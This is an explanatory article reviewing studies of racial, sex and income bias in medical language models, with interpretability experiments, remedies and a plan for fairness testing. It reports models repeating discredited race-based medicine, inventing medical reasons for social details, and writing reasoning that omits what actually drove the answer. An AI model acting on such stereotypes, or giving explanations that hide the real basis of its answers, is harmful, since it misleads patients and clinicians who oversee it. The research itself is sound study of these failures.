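In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,000 short cases for each of 18 diseases and compared the invented patients with real US patients. Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) reported that GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients were Black in 97% of cases and Black women in 81%. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases, varying the patient's race and gender. Its lists of possible diagnoses were more likely to include diseases stereotypically linked to the patient's group.

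Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the first test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are newer than GPT-4 and work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models wrote 36,000 cases. For each disease, the researchers subtracted each group's share of real US patients from its share of the invented patients.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
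|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |
| Diseases with a gap above 20 points for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Diseases with a gap above 20 points for gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The comparison between models is rough because the GPT-4 figures come from the original study, whose prompts didn't always specify the United States. The comparison shows no sign that reasoning made the invented patients more representative.

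The models may have described a typical patient each time instead of a realistic mix. If 60% of people with a disease are women, a model that always describes the most common kind of patient will describe only women. This could explain the results for gender, because the models consistently overrepresented whichever gender was more common.

Always describing the most common patient can't explain all the results for race. Both models included too many Black patients with high blood pressure, but most Americans with high blood pressure are white. If 55% of Black adults and 45% of white adults had the condition, and there were five times as many white adults, white patients would outnumber Black patients by about four to one. A model that always described the most common patient would then describe only white patients.

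The models seem to have chosen the group with the highest rate of disease instead of the group with the most patients. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1 used phrases such as "more prevalent in" in its written reasoning when it chose the patient's demographics, but cited no figures. Docking and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may even strengthen stereotypes by bringing up these associations, though 20 cases are too few to establish that.

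### Guessing the patient's sex

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, used 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They ran three experiments on four models, repeating each prompt ten times:

- The case omitted the patient's sex, and the model had to answer "male" or "female".
- The case was the same, but the model could also decline to choose.
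- The case stated that the patient was male or female, and the model listed the five most likely diagnoses. The researchers combined the ten runs into one list for each sex.

The table shows the results at a temperature of 0.5. Two lists count as different if at least one diagnosis appears in only one of them.

| Model | Answered "female" when it had to choose | Declined when it could | Male and female lists differed |
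|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% | 78% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 80% | 58% |

When forced to guess a patient's sex, all four models labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female, and every cardiology and urology patient male. Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that real disease rates can't explain such a complete split, since depression and anxiety are only 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men. But a model that has to guess will be right most often if it always names the sex in which the condition is more common. The 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one case, and a result of 100% may come from a single patient.

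Most of the guesses disappeared when the models could decline. DeepSeek still assigned a sex in 42% of its answers, although the cases gave it no good reason to.

The differences between the diagnosis lists look more serious, but the study does not report how often two lists for the same sex differed. The share of lists that differed between the sexes rose from 54–66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 72–90% at 1.0, which is consistent with random variation causing part of the difference.

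The lists also had a lot in common. The researchers scored the overlap by dividing the number of shared diagnoses by the number of distinct diagnoses across both lists. Two lists of five that share four diagnoses score 4/6, or 0.67. At a temperature of 0.5, the average scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, so typically about one diagnosis in five was different. The experiment can't show how much of that difference came from the patient's sex.

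### Plausible patients, unrealistic population

Developers and researchers sometimes use LLMs to simulate patients, for example to test a screening tool. A reviewer who checks the simulated patients one at a time may find nothing wrong, even if the group as a whole doesn't match any real population.

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four models fill in mental health questionnaires as people from 120 groups, each defined by a combination of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The prompts told the models to answer according to how likely symptoms were in the person's group. One questionnaire was the PHQ-8, which scores depression from 0 to 24. Doctors usually consider treatment at scores of 10 or more.

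The simulated patients were convincing individually. A diagnosis of depression requires either low mood or a loss of interest, and 97.3% of the patients with raised scores had at least one of these. As a population, however, they differed greatly from the adults in a large US health survey. The table leaves out simulated transgender patients because the survey has no figures to compare them with.

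| PHQ-8 score | US adults, per 1,000 | Simulated patients, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 771 | about 265 |
| 5–9 | 154 | 553 |
| 10 or more | 75 | 182 |
| 20 or more (also counted in the row above) | 6 | 0 |

A clinic that planned its services around these simulated patients would expect more than twice as many people to need treatment as actually do. Testing a screening tool on them would not show whether the tool recognises severe depression.

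The models exaggerated some differences between groups and failed to reproduce others. Real adults with low incomes score 2.0 points higher than those with high incomes, but the simulated gap was 4.75 points. Real Black adults score 0.33 points higher than white adults, but the simulated Black patients scored 0.13 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between Hispanic and white adults also disappeared. A researcher who used the simulated patients to study inequality would overestimate the effect of income and miss the racial gaps.

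Part of the mismatch arises because the survey ran from 2005 to 2018, and depression scores have risen since. Using a survey from 2021 to 2023 reduces the excess by about 0.9 to 1.3 points in every group, but doesn't eliminate it in any. Keough also gave the models each description 30 times under each type of prompt, instead of asking for 30 different people. A model that gives a typical answer each time will rarely produce someone severely ill, so the missing severe cases may be partly due to the design. The inflated averages are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how varied the patients are.

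### An instruction can add a group

A model can also bring up a patient's race or income because of an instruction that doesn't mention the patient. Mardian and Liu tested this in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) by giving 47 models 500 questions from each of four medical test sets. Each question appeared in four forms: alone, with an irrelevant sentence, with a neutral sentence about good clinical reasoning, and with a sentence asking for attention to diversity and equity.

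The equity sentence raised the share of answers that introduced an unstated demographic attribute from 0.7% to 33.1%, and it did so in all 47 models. The irrelevant sentence left the share at 0.7%, and the neutral one had little effect, so the increase came from the content of the equity sentence and not the extra text. The share ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the equity sentence was worded.

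Many of these additions follow from the instruction, since asking a model to consider disparities naturally leads it to mention groups. General statements about a population made up 91% of the additions, and harmful cases were much rarer. The table shows what LLM judges found per 1,000 answers to questions with the equity sentence. One answer can appear in several rows.

| What happened | Answers per 1,000 |
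|---|---|
| The answer introduced an unstated attribute | 331 |
| The addition changed the option the model chose | 24 |
| The reasoning relied on a stereotype | 9 |
| The answer attached the attribute to the patient | 7 |
| The added claim was false | 3 |

In one question, a 40-year-old woman has a painless, growing swelling in her neck, symptoms of an overactive thyroid and a normal blood test for inflammation. The right answer is silent thyroiditis, a temporary inflammation of the thyroid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it when the question appeared alone and when it came with either the irrelevant or the neutral sentence. With the equity sentence, the model discussed rates in "Black and Hispanic women", although the question never gave the woman's race, and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis, which usually makes the thyroid underactive.

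Of the answers that changed, 99.8% moved towards a wrong option. Yet overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 72.8% to 72.0%. It would have fallen by 2.4 points if every changed answer had otherwise been right. Some of those answers may have been wrong anyway, or the sentence may have helped with other questions. The models answered multiple-choice questions, so the study doesn't show what happens in a long conversation, where a patient could correct a wrong assumption.

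### From a group to the advice

When the patient's group is in the prompt, it can affect how the model writes as well as what it recommends. Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, had Llama 3 8B, a small model, answer 42,000 medical questions from 84 types of patient who differed in age, sex and ethnicity. They measured how easy the advice was to read with the Flesch formula, in which a higher score means easier text:

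reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Advice for intersex patients had an average readability score of −3.5, compared with 4.8 for women and 5.9 for men. Among ethnic groups, American Indian and Alaska Native patients got the least readable advice in all five medical areas, with an average score of −8.7 for mental health.

These scores are implausibly low for every group. Plain English scores about 60 to 70. An answer averaging 1.6 syllables per word would need sentences of about 65 words to score 5. Chatbots rarely write sentences that long, but they often write bulleted lists, and software may count a list without full stops as one sentence. If that happened here, one or two extra bullet points could produce a nine-point gap. The researchers also didn't check whether the advice was correct, so the longer answers might have contained useful information.

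Results from other studies of wording are mixed. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes one study in which the reading level of simplified radiology reports varied with the patient's race, for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In another, the tone of GPT's healthcare text didn't differ significantly between racial groups.

*Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (2025) looked at which topics GPT-4 includes in nursing plans. The model wrote 9,600 plans for one situation, in which a nurse fails to get a needle into a heart patient's vein and the patient becomes upset and insults the nurse. The researchers varied the patient's age, sex, income, education and home area, and ran each of the 96 combinations 100 times, enough to average out most of the ordinary variation between runs.

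Nearly every plan covered communication and emotional support. Other topics depended on the patient:

- Plans for patients aged 65 or over were 1.62 times as likely to involve the family as plans for the comparison age group, and 1.33 times as likely to mention pain relief or medication.
- Plans for rural patients were 1.23 times as likely to involve the family as plans for urban patients.
- Plans for patients with low incomes were 0.90 times as likely to suggest changes to the surroundings, such as a quieter room, as plans for patients with high incomes.

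Some older patients want a relative with them, but so do some younger ones. Asking patients would be better than assuming their preference from their age.

A missing topic doesn't always make a plan worse. Experienced nurses rated 500 of the plans on a five-point scale. Plans for low-income patients scored 0.33 points higher for completeness than plans for middle-income patients. Plans for men scored 0.34 points higher for safety than plans for women. The difference in safety is more worrying than a missing topic, because the patient's sex shouldn't affect how safely a nurse handles a failed needle. The study used only one situation and one model, now old.

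*Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a fact applied to an individual. The researchers asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. The children differed in one respect, such as race or family income, and the prompt said that "all other conditions are equal". Some prompts also gave both children the same risk factor, such as too little sleep.

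When two children shared a risk factor, the chatbots chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 comparisons and never chose the high-income one. When one child was Black and the other white, six of the seven chatbots chose the Black child in most comparisons, while the seventh, ChatGPT, always answered that the risks were equal.

Childhood obesity is more common in low-income families, and in the United States it is more common among Black children than white children. But much of the difference comes from food, exercise and neighbourhoods. If those are equal, a doctor can infer much less about a child's risk from family income, just as the doctor could infer nothing more from group membership once they knew whether the patient smoked.

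The chatbots' answers may reflect a different reading of the prompt, though. "All other conditions are equal" could mean that the children eat and exercise alike, or only that the prompt gives no other information about them. On the second reading, the low-income child is the better guess. A good answer would explain both readings instead of just choosing a child.

The chatbots' reasoning was also unstable. Adding the same risk factor to both children changed the answer in 32% of comparisons, and in 52% of those between an urban and a rural child. Some of these changes may be random, since each prompt ran only three times. None of the chatbots used stigmatising language when asked about a single child whose group the prompt didn't state, so an evaluator who read only those answers would have missed the pattern.

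### False claims about race

Some claims that models make are wrong about the whole population. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) tested for such claims by asking ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. All four models repeated discredited claims in at least some answers.

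Every model falsely claimed that skin thickness differs between Black and white people. Claude sometimes gave biological reasons for a difference in pain threshold, while GPT-4 correctly answered each time that there was none. All the models correctly rejected the idea that white people have larger brains. Their developers may have trained them to handle the most notorious claims, but hadn't published enough about the training for Omiye and colleagues to tell.

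When asked about lung capacity, GPT-4 said in one answer that normal values for Black people are 10–15% lower than for white people of the same age and size. This false standard can do harm. Suppose a Black man can breathe out 3.2 litres, and the expected value for his age and height is 4.0 litres. He is at 80% of normal, which might prompt a doctor to investigate. If the doctor first lowers the expected value to 3.5 litres because of his race, the man is at 91% and looks healthy. Medicine has since reconsidered race-specific lung formulas, the subject of *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026).

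The models gave erroneous race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned a Black man or woman. But for kidney function, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended the old race adjustment even when the question didn't mention race.

Later tests showed some improvement. Pfohl and colleagues put the same nine questions to Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, two medical models from Google. Med-PaLM 2 correctly rejected false premises about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race, but some of the problems Omiye's team had found remained. Ansari, Fanous and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases*, cite another study in which the share of answers free of debunked racial claims ranged from 22% for Falcon-7B to 76% for Claude 2.

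In one test, clinicians, engineers and students tried to provoke bad answers with 382 medical prompts. Reviewers found discrimination or false stereotypes in 30 of GPT-3.5's answers (7.9%) and 20 of GPT-4's (5.2%). These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the testers were looking for failures.

All of these models are old by late 2026. The recent pain audit by Young and Matthews found no significant racial differences in ratings or treatment, but it didn't test how the models answer direct questions about race and pain. A model could rate two patients' pain equally and still give a false answer about pain thresholds.

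A newer benchmark, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed*, tests whether models can tell if a medical answer relies on harmful race-based reasoning. It covers 167 items and 13 models, and the lab lists it as saturated, meaning scores are now too high to distinguish the best models. But it doesn't test whether models avoid this reasoning in their own answers. A model that spots the false lung standard in someone else's answer might still use it when a user asks how to calculate a Black man's lung capacity.

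## Why does context shift the answer, and which remedies work?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why patient context shifts a model's answer. The model may have learned links between groups and illnesses from its training text. Developers may have trained it to respond carefully when a prompt names a group. The model may also treat an instruction about fairness as a request to write about groups. The evidence is strongest for learned links, because researchers have found them inside models and changed the models' answers by altering the links.

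### Finding sex and race inside a model

An LLM processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one prompt into another to find out what they do.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used the method on OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real US patients. The experiment had four steps:

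1. Give the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and save the activations for "Male" at one layer.
2. Ask the model to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis.
3. When it processes the name of the disease, replace the activations at that layer with the saved ones.
4. Check the sex of the patient it describes.

The researchers repeated this for each layer and token, and scored each replacement:

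rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model writes "Male" without the replacement, and p* is the probability with it. A rise from 2% to 51% scores 0.5 because it is half the largest possible increase. The score was highest at a middle layer, on the last token of the disease's name. Copying the activations there unchanged had little effect, but doubling them made every invented patient male and left the rest of the description much the same.

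Activations taken from "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer worked just as well. They changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people such as nurses and secretaries. The model therefore seems to represent maleness similarly whether the text states it or a disease implies it.

Race was harder to change. It was spread over early and middle layers, and replacing activations at a single layer had a weaker effect than it did for sex. Replacing several neighbouring layers at once worked better.

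The researchers then tested whether these activations also affect medical judgments. They gave the model 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. When testing the effect of sex, they first replaced words such as "she" with "patient". The model answered "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often with the female activations than with the male ones, and 8.3 points more often with the Black activations than with the white ones.

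### Switching off a feature for race

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

Researchers searched two Gemma 2 models for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital note was about a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race, yet in the larger model, this feature was more active for a Black patient's note than for a white patient's 72% of the time.

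The feature responded to "African American" and to conditions that are relatively common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. When the researchers increased its activity and asked whether patients might become belligerent, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing the activity of a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

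Just stating a patient's race would probably have a much smaller effect. The researchers chose how much to increase the feature partly based on how many "yes" answers resulted. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so increasing it may have added violence directly as well as race. The experiment is good evidence that these models link race with violence, but it doesn't reliably show how much the link matters in ordinary use.

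Switching the feature off increased the variety of invented patients more than an instruction to avoid stereotypes did. The table shows the percentage of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | No remedy | Fairness instruction | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

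The same remedy had very little effect when the models assessed real patients' notes. The larger model's odds of classifying a patient as at risk of fibroids were about 1.67 times as high when her note listed her as African-American as when it listed her as white. Switching off the model's race-related features reduced this ratio only to about 1.58. In three of the five tests, switching them off made no difference.

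Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the test about cocaine, the instruction overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be mixed up with clinical concepts in real notes, so removing it completely could also remove medical information.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, also found that information about race is spread over many parts of a model. They gave three small models sentences from clinical notes that hinted at race through a language or country, and asked for the patient's race. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients Asian. Reversing the effect of neurons linked to explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of Llama's main type of error. Doing the same with neurons linked to languages and countries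 worked less well. Stronger changes could also stop a model from answering, and at the highest setting Qwen2.5-7B gave no usable answer 63% of the time. The study tested only guesses about race, so it doesn't show whether the same change would make a diagnosis or treatment fairer.

These experiments show that small open models contain links between groups and illnesses, and that the links can affect medical answers. Training text is the most likely source of the links, but the experiments don't trace them to particular texts. Confirming the source would require training similar models on different text and comparing them.

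### Careful answers to explicit labels

In their pain audit, Young and Matthews found only a few small differences, and these favoured Black patients. They suggest that developers have trained newer models to be careful with race and sex, which could explain the result. If so, an audit that states race explicitly would make a model look fairer than it is for patients who reveal their race only through a name or dialect.

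The depression experiment hints at this. The gap between Black and white patients was 8.3 points when Ahsan and colleagues altered the model's activations, but 4.3 when they stated the patient's race in the prompt. A model trained to be careful with explicit demographic labels would produce that pattern. However, the larger gap varied a lot between prompts (± 5.8 points), and for sex the two methods gave almost the same gap (3.5 and 3.6 points).

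The explanation is therefore still conjecture. A direct test would run the same pain cases on a model before and after its developers trained it to handle sensitive subjects. If the small shifts towards Black patients appeared only afterwards, and only with explicit labels, the training would be the likely cause.

### Instructions that invite the model to use a group

In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu hypothesize that models treat a sentence about equity as a request for content, which would explain why they add groups that weren't in the question. If so, models that follow instructions well should add groups more often, and the four leading commercial models did so most often, in 49% of answers. But open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters added groups in 37% of answers, compared with 26% for large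 open models, which fits the hypothesis less well.

A prompt can also include an explicit instruction to use irrelevant details. In *Robust or Suggestible?*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) used 1,000 reports of side effects in cancer patients to ask two models whether each side effect would happen. They gave the answer as "Yes" in the prompt, then added a social detail, such as the patient's housing, and told the model to incorporate it and re-evaluate.

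The models often changed their answers when given patient context. Acting as a general practitioner, ChatGPT-4o kept the correct "Yes" for 76.3% of homeless patients but only 51.8% of homeowners. One explanation the models generated was that part-time workers had a lower risk of overdose because they had less stress. Another was that high school graduates were more likely to lose their hair during cancer treatment.

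Liu and colleagues describe the changes as bias, but a model told to use someone's housing could hardly ignore it and still follow the prompt. The results show that models will invent medical reasons for a detail when an instruction presents it as important, but not how often they would use the detail if the prompt merely mentioned it.

A sensible remedy is to ask the model for a specific behaviour instead of raising a topic. "Give the same advice unless a stated medical fact supports a difference" leaves the model less room to invent differences than "consider disparities between groups". A developer would still need to test the new wording, since it could also discourage justified differences in advice.

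### Does the written reasoning mention the patient's group?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it may not show a doctor that race affected the answer. Ahsan and Wallace increased the race feature and searched the explanations that followed. None mentioned race as a reason for expecting belligerence. One cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medicine instead.

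In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied the link between reasoning and answers more broadly by changing details in medical exam questions, such as by reversing a symptom, replacing "acute" with "chronic", or changing the patient's age or sex. In the open models, 72.9% of the changes had no visible effect on either the reasoning or the answer. After one change from "acute" to "chronic" mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form.

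Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 changed questions, and in 98.5% of cases they kept the original answer or judged the question ambiguous. Surprisingly, though, the reasoning rarely mentioned the new detail. A model might use a detail without mentioning it, so the researchers ran two tests. Deleting or altering steps in the reasoning changed accuracy by a median of about zero. Asking for reasoning instead of a direct answer lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 points.

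In these models, the written reasoning often had little influence on the answer, though it could still help a doctor check the medicine. The tests used multiple-choice questions and mostly small models, and the researchers did not store the commercial models' reasoning. The results cover age and sex but not race, and they may not apply to the strongest current models.

The clinicians reviewed 75 of the changed answers and agreed that 10 were harmful. In one, a patient with signs of sepsis was reclassified as non-urgent after a change in demographic details. A reviewer who looked only for biased statements in the reasoning could miss an error like this.

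### Why hiding the group is not enough

Deleting race or sex from the prompt to reduce bias can remove information that matters, such as the sex of a patient who needs zolpidem. It also may not hide the group, because a name can suggest it and a note about an interpreter can suggest where the patient comes from. The Gemma experiment showed that a model can pick up signs of race even when very few notes state it.

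A developer could go further and train a model until nobody can work out a patient's group from its activations. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that this would neither guarantee equal treatment nor preserve accuracy. Their examples are medical images, but the argument also applies to text.

Let z be the model's internal representation of a patient and g the patient's group. A blind representation has the same distribution in every group:

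P(z | g) = P(z)

The model computes its prediction from z, so it must predict the disease equally often in each group. If the disease is more common in one of them, some predictions have to be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in group A have the disease and 20 of 1,000 in group B. The best a blind model could do if it flagged 60 in each group would be:

| Out of 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
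|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Flagged by the model | 60 | 60 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 40 |

The error rate is 4% in each group, and the two rates add up to the 8-point difference in disease rates. Changing the number of flags could move errors from one group to the other, but the total could never be lower than 8%. A model that recognised every case correctly would fail the test of blindness because it would flag group A more often.

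A weaker rule requires the representation to match across groups only among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows for different disease rates but not for differences in severity. If most ill patients in group A have severe disease and most in group B have mild disease, the model would have to represent some mild cases in B like severe cases in A. Two equally ill patients could then get different risk scores because of their group, even though the rule was meant to ensure equal treatment.

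Under another approach, a model should give the same prediction when only the patient's group changes. With an X-ray, it's unclear what changing only the group would mean. A male version of a woman's X-ray might need a different chest shape, different organ sizes and less breast tissue, and some of those differences may matter for the diagnosis. This is easier with text, because a tester can change one word, but the rest of the record may still reflect how doctors have treated the patient's original group.

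Petersen and colleagues conclude that finding group information inside a model isn't by itself evidence of unfairness. This information can even help if the model learns the physical differences that matter for the task instead of relying on a crude category. They recommend checking accuracy in each group, collecting better data where it is low, and checking the labels for errors.

### Instructions and corrections compared

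*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) compared several remedies on the same task. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to determine from discharge summaries whether the patient had each of 16 diseases. They ran every note with the patient labelled male and then female. The answer changed for 25.1% of notes overall and for 53.5% when the disease was high blood pressure, although the clinical evidence was the same.

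Their own remedy measures how far the model leans towards "yes" or "no" at each layer. If an early layer and the last layer lean the same way and the lean has grown, software pushes the answer further in that direction. If both lean towards "yes" but the lean hasn't grown enough, the software pushes the answer towards "no". If the layers disagree, it leaves the answer alone. The researchers don't have to know which detail is misleading the model.

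| Remedy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to use clinical findings only | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Tell the model to be objective and neutral | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| Adjust selected answers using the layers | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |

Both instructions made the model less accurate, even though the share of wrong answers they corrected was larger than the share of right answers they made wrong. The model had started with about seven times as many right answers as wrong ones. An instruction that makes 3.6% of the right answers wrong therefore has to correct about a quarter of the wrong ones to keep accuracy the same.

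The layer method raised accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points. With it, the share of notes in which the patient's sex changed the answer fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. The share fell to 38.0% for high blood pressure but rose for two of the 16 diseases. The method also needs a fixed set of answers, so it can't correct a chatbot's open-ended advice.

Two other methods add a correction, calculated from pairs of prompts, to the model's activations. On data not used for training, they produced net gains of 3 and 19 right answers, compared with 146 for the layer method.

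Giving the model relevant cases may work better than telling it to be fair. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) adds representative past cases to the prompt and reports gains in both accuracy and fairness. Giving the model similar past cases also improved triage in the Korean hospital study. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, conclude more cautiously that having a model retrieve information before it ranks diagnoses may reduce some forms of explicit racial bias.

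### Training a model to give consistent answers

Retraining can reduce bias without an extra instruction in every conversation. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, trained four small models on about 1,500 medical questions. For each question they took these steps:

1. Ask a stronger model, Gemini, to answer a version that doesn't mention the patient's group.
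2. Add a randomly chosen sex, race or ethnicity to the question.
3. Have the small model answer this new version twice.
4. Prefer whichever answer is closer in meaning to Gemini's, and train the small model to favour it.

The training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ[(β / |w|) log P(w | x) − (β / |l|) log P(l | x) − γ]

Here x is the question with the demographic detail, w is the preferred answer and l is the other one. Dividing by their lengths, |w| and |l|, stops the model from favouring an answer only because it is short. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than the other. The target margin is set by γ and the scale by β.

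Before training, the medical model OpenBioLLM had gaps between groups of more than 15 percentage points on 6 of 10 questions about scans, the largest being 35 points. After training, the average largest gap between groups fell in every model, for scans and for specialist referrals. In a separate test of how models perceive patients, significant differences between groups disappeared.

The researchers found no major fall in accuracy on 500 questions from PubMedQA. This result is reassuring but limited evidence, because the questions are about what research abstracts show, not what a patient should do. A model could score just as well on them and still give worse advice about pain.

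The training also worked, though slightly less well, when each small model acted as its own teacher. This suggests that much of the benefit came from making answers consistent rather than from copying a fairer model. But training for consistency would also have taught the models to ignore sex in a question about zolpidem if nobody had removed that question from the training data. Poulain and colleagues therefore say that developers must check that no training question has an answer that should differ between groups.

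Aljohani and colleagues also reduced unwanted changes by training a model further, using triage cases. The retrained model still changed its urgency rating for 8.5% of children when their commercial insurance was mentioned, and most of those changes lowered the urgency. Developers therefore have to test a model again after retraining, including with details that sound favourable.

### Asking the patient for the missing fact

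If a model infers something about a patient from her group, it may be able to get that information from her directly. In the earlier smoking example, the patient's group no longer mattered once she had said whether she smoked. Getting the information directly can make a system more accurate and end its use of her group.

Asking questions works only if the model uses the answers. It might ask whether a Black patient has sickle cell disease, be told no, and still give the disease too much weight. Questions also take time, and in an emergency, such as when someone has had chest tightness for two hours, a chatbot shouldn't make them complete a questionnaire before telling them to call an ambulance.

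The experiments above gave models a complete prompt and scored one answer, so they can't show how well this remedy works. A trial could assign patients with known diagnoses to two versions of a chatbot, only one of which may ask questions. Comparing the two versions' accuracy within each patient group would show whether the questions helped every group, and counting unfinished conversations would show whether they made more patients quit.

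### Can clinicians catch biased advice?

Hospitals often rely on a doctor to catch an AI system's mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in which access to an LLM did not automatically improve doctors' diagnoses. Bias may be harder to catch than other mistakes, because a doctor sees one patient at a time and can't compare the advice with what another patient would have received.

In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. Some saw predictions from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to overdiagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used helped very little, as accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level.

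The way a system presents its advice can affect whether users adopt its bias. In 2022, Hammaad Adam and colleagues asked 954 people, 438 of them clinicians, how to respond to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, participants' decisions showed no bias by race or religion. When a biased system recommended calling the police, participants chose to do so more often for Black and Muslim men. When the system only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions didn't show this bias.

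In a more recent trial, from 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The doctors answered questions about the case, then consulted GPT-4 and could change their answers. Encouragingly, scores rose by a similar amount for both patients, from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The trial shows that doctors will change their decisions after seeing an LLM's advice. It can't show whether they would notice biased advice, because it didn't deliberately give them any.

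## What should a fairness evaluation of medical AI check?

A hospital has to test a medical chatbot for bias before patients depend on it, because fairness instructions don't reliably remove bias and doctors don't reliably notice what remains. The test needs an answer key. If the chatbot gives a man and a woman different doses of a sleeping pill, an evaluator can't tell whether that is a fault unless someone has already worked out what each of them should get.

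### Write the answer key first

For each decision that the system will influence, clinicians should record which attributes may change the advice, in which direction and on what evidence. Some entries might look like this:

| Decision | What may change the advice | Permitted direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dose of zolpidem | Sex | 5 mg for women, 5 or 10 mg for men | US drug label |
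| Whether to continue lisinopril | Pregnancy | Stop the drug | US drug label |
| Whether to test for HLA-B*15:02 before giving carbamazepine | Ancestry | Test patients from populations where the variant is common | US drug label |
| Whether to scan after a head injury | Age | Scan older patients more readily | Older people bleed more easily inside the skull |
| What to do about two hours of chest tightness at 45 | Diabetes | Only towards more urgent care | Diabetes raises the risk of heart disease |

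If a row doesn't list an attribute, that attribute shouldn't change the decision. Income, for example, shouldn't affect who gets a scan after a head injury. When an attribute should change the decision, the evaluation should also check the direction of the change. A chatbot that started women on 10 mg of zolpidem and men on 5 mg would be adjusting for sex in the wrong direction.

Clinicians should decide the entries in the answer key before they see any of the AI's answers, since it's easy to justify a difference afterwards. If they disagree, the key can give a range of acceptable advice. Each entry also needs a date, because a key from 2020 might have counted the race adjustment in the old kidney function formula as correct.

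### Test the answers

The evaluator can start with pairs of messages that should get different advice. For example, in one version of a message about lisinopril the patient is 20 weeks pregnant, and in the other she isn't. The system passes only if both answers are right.

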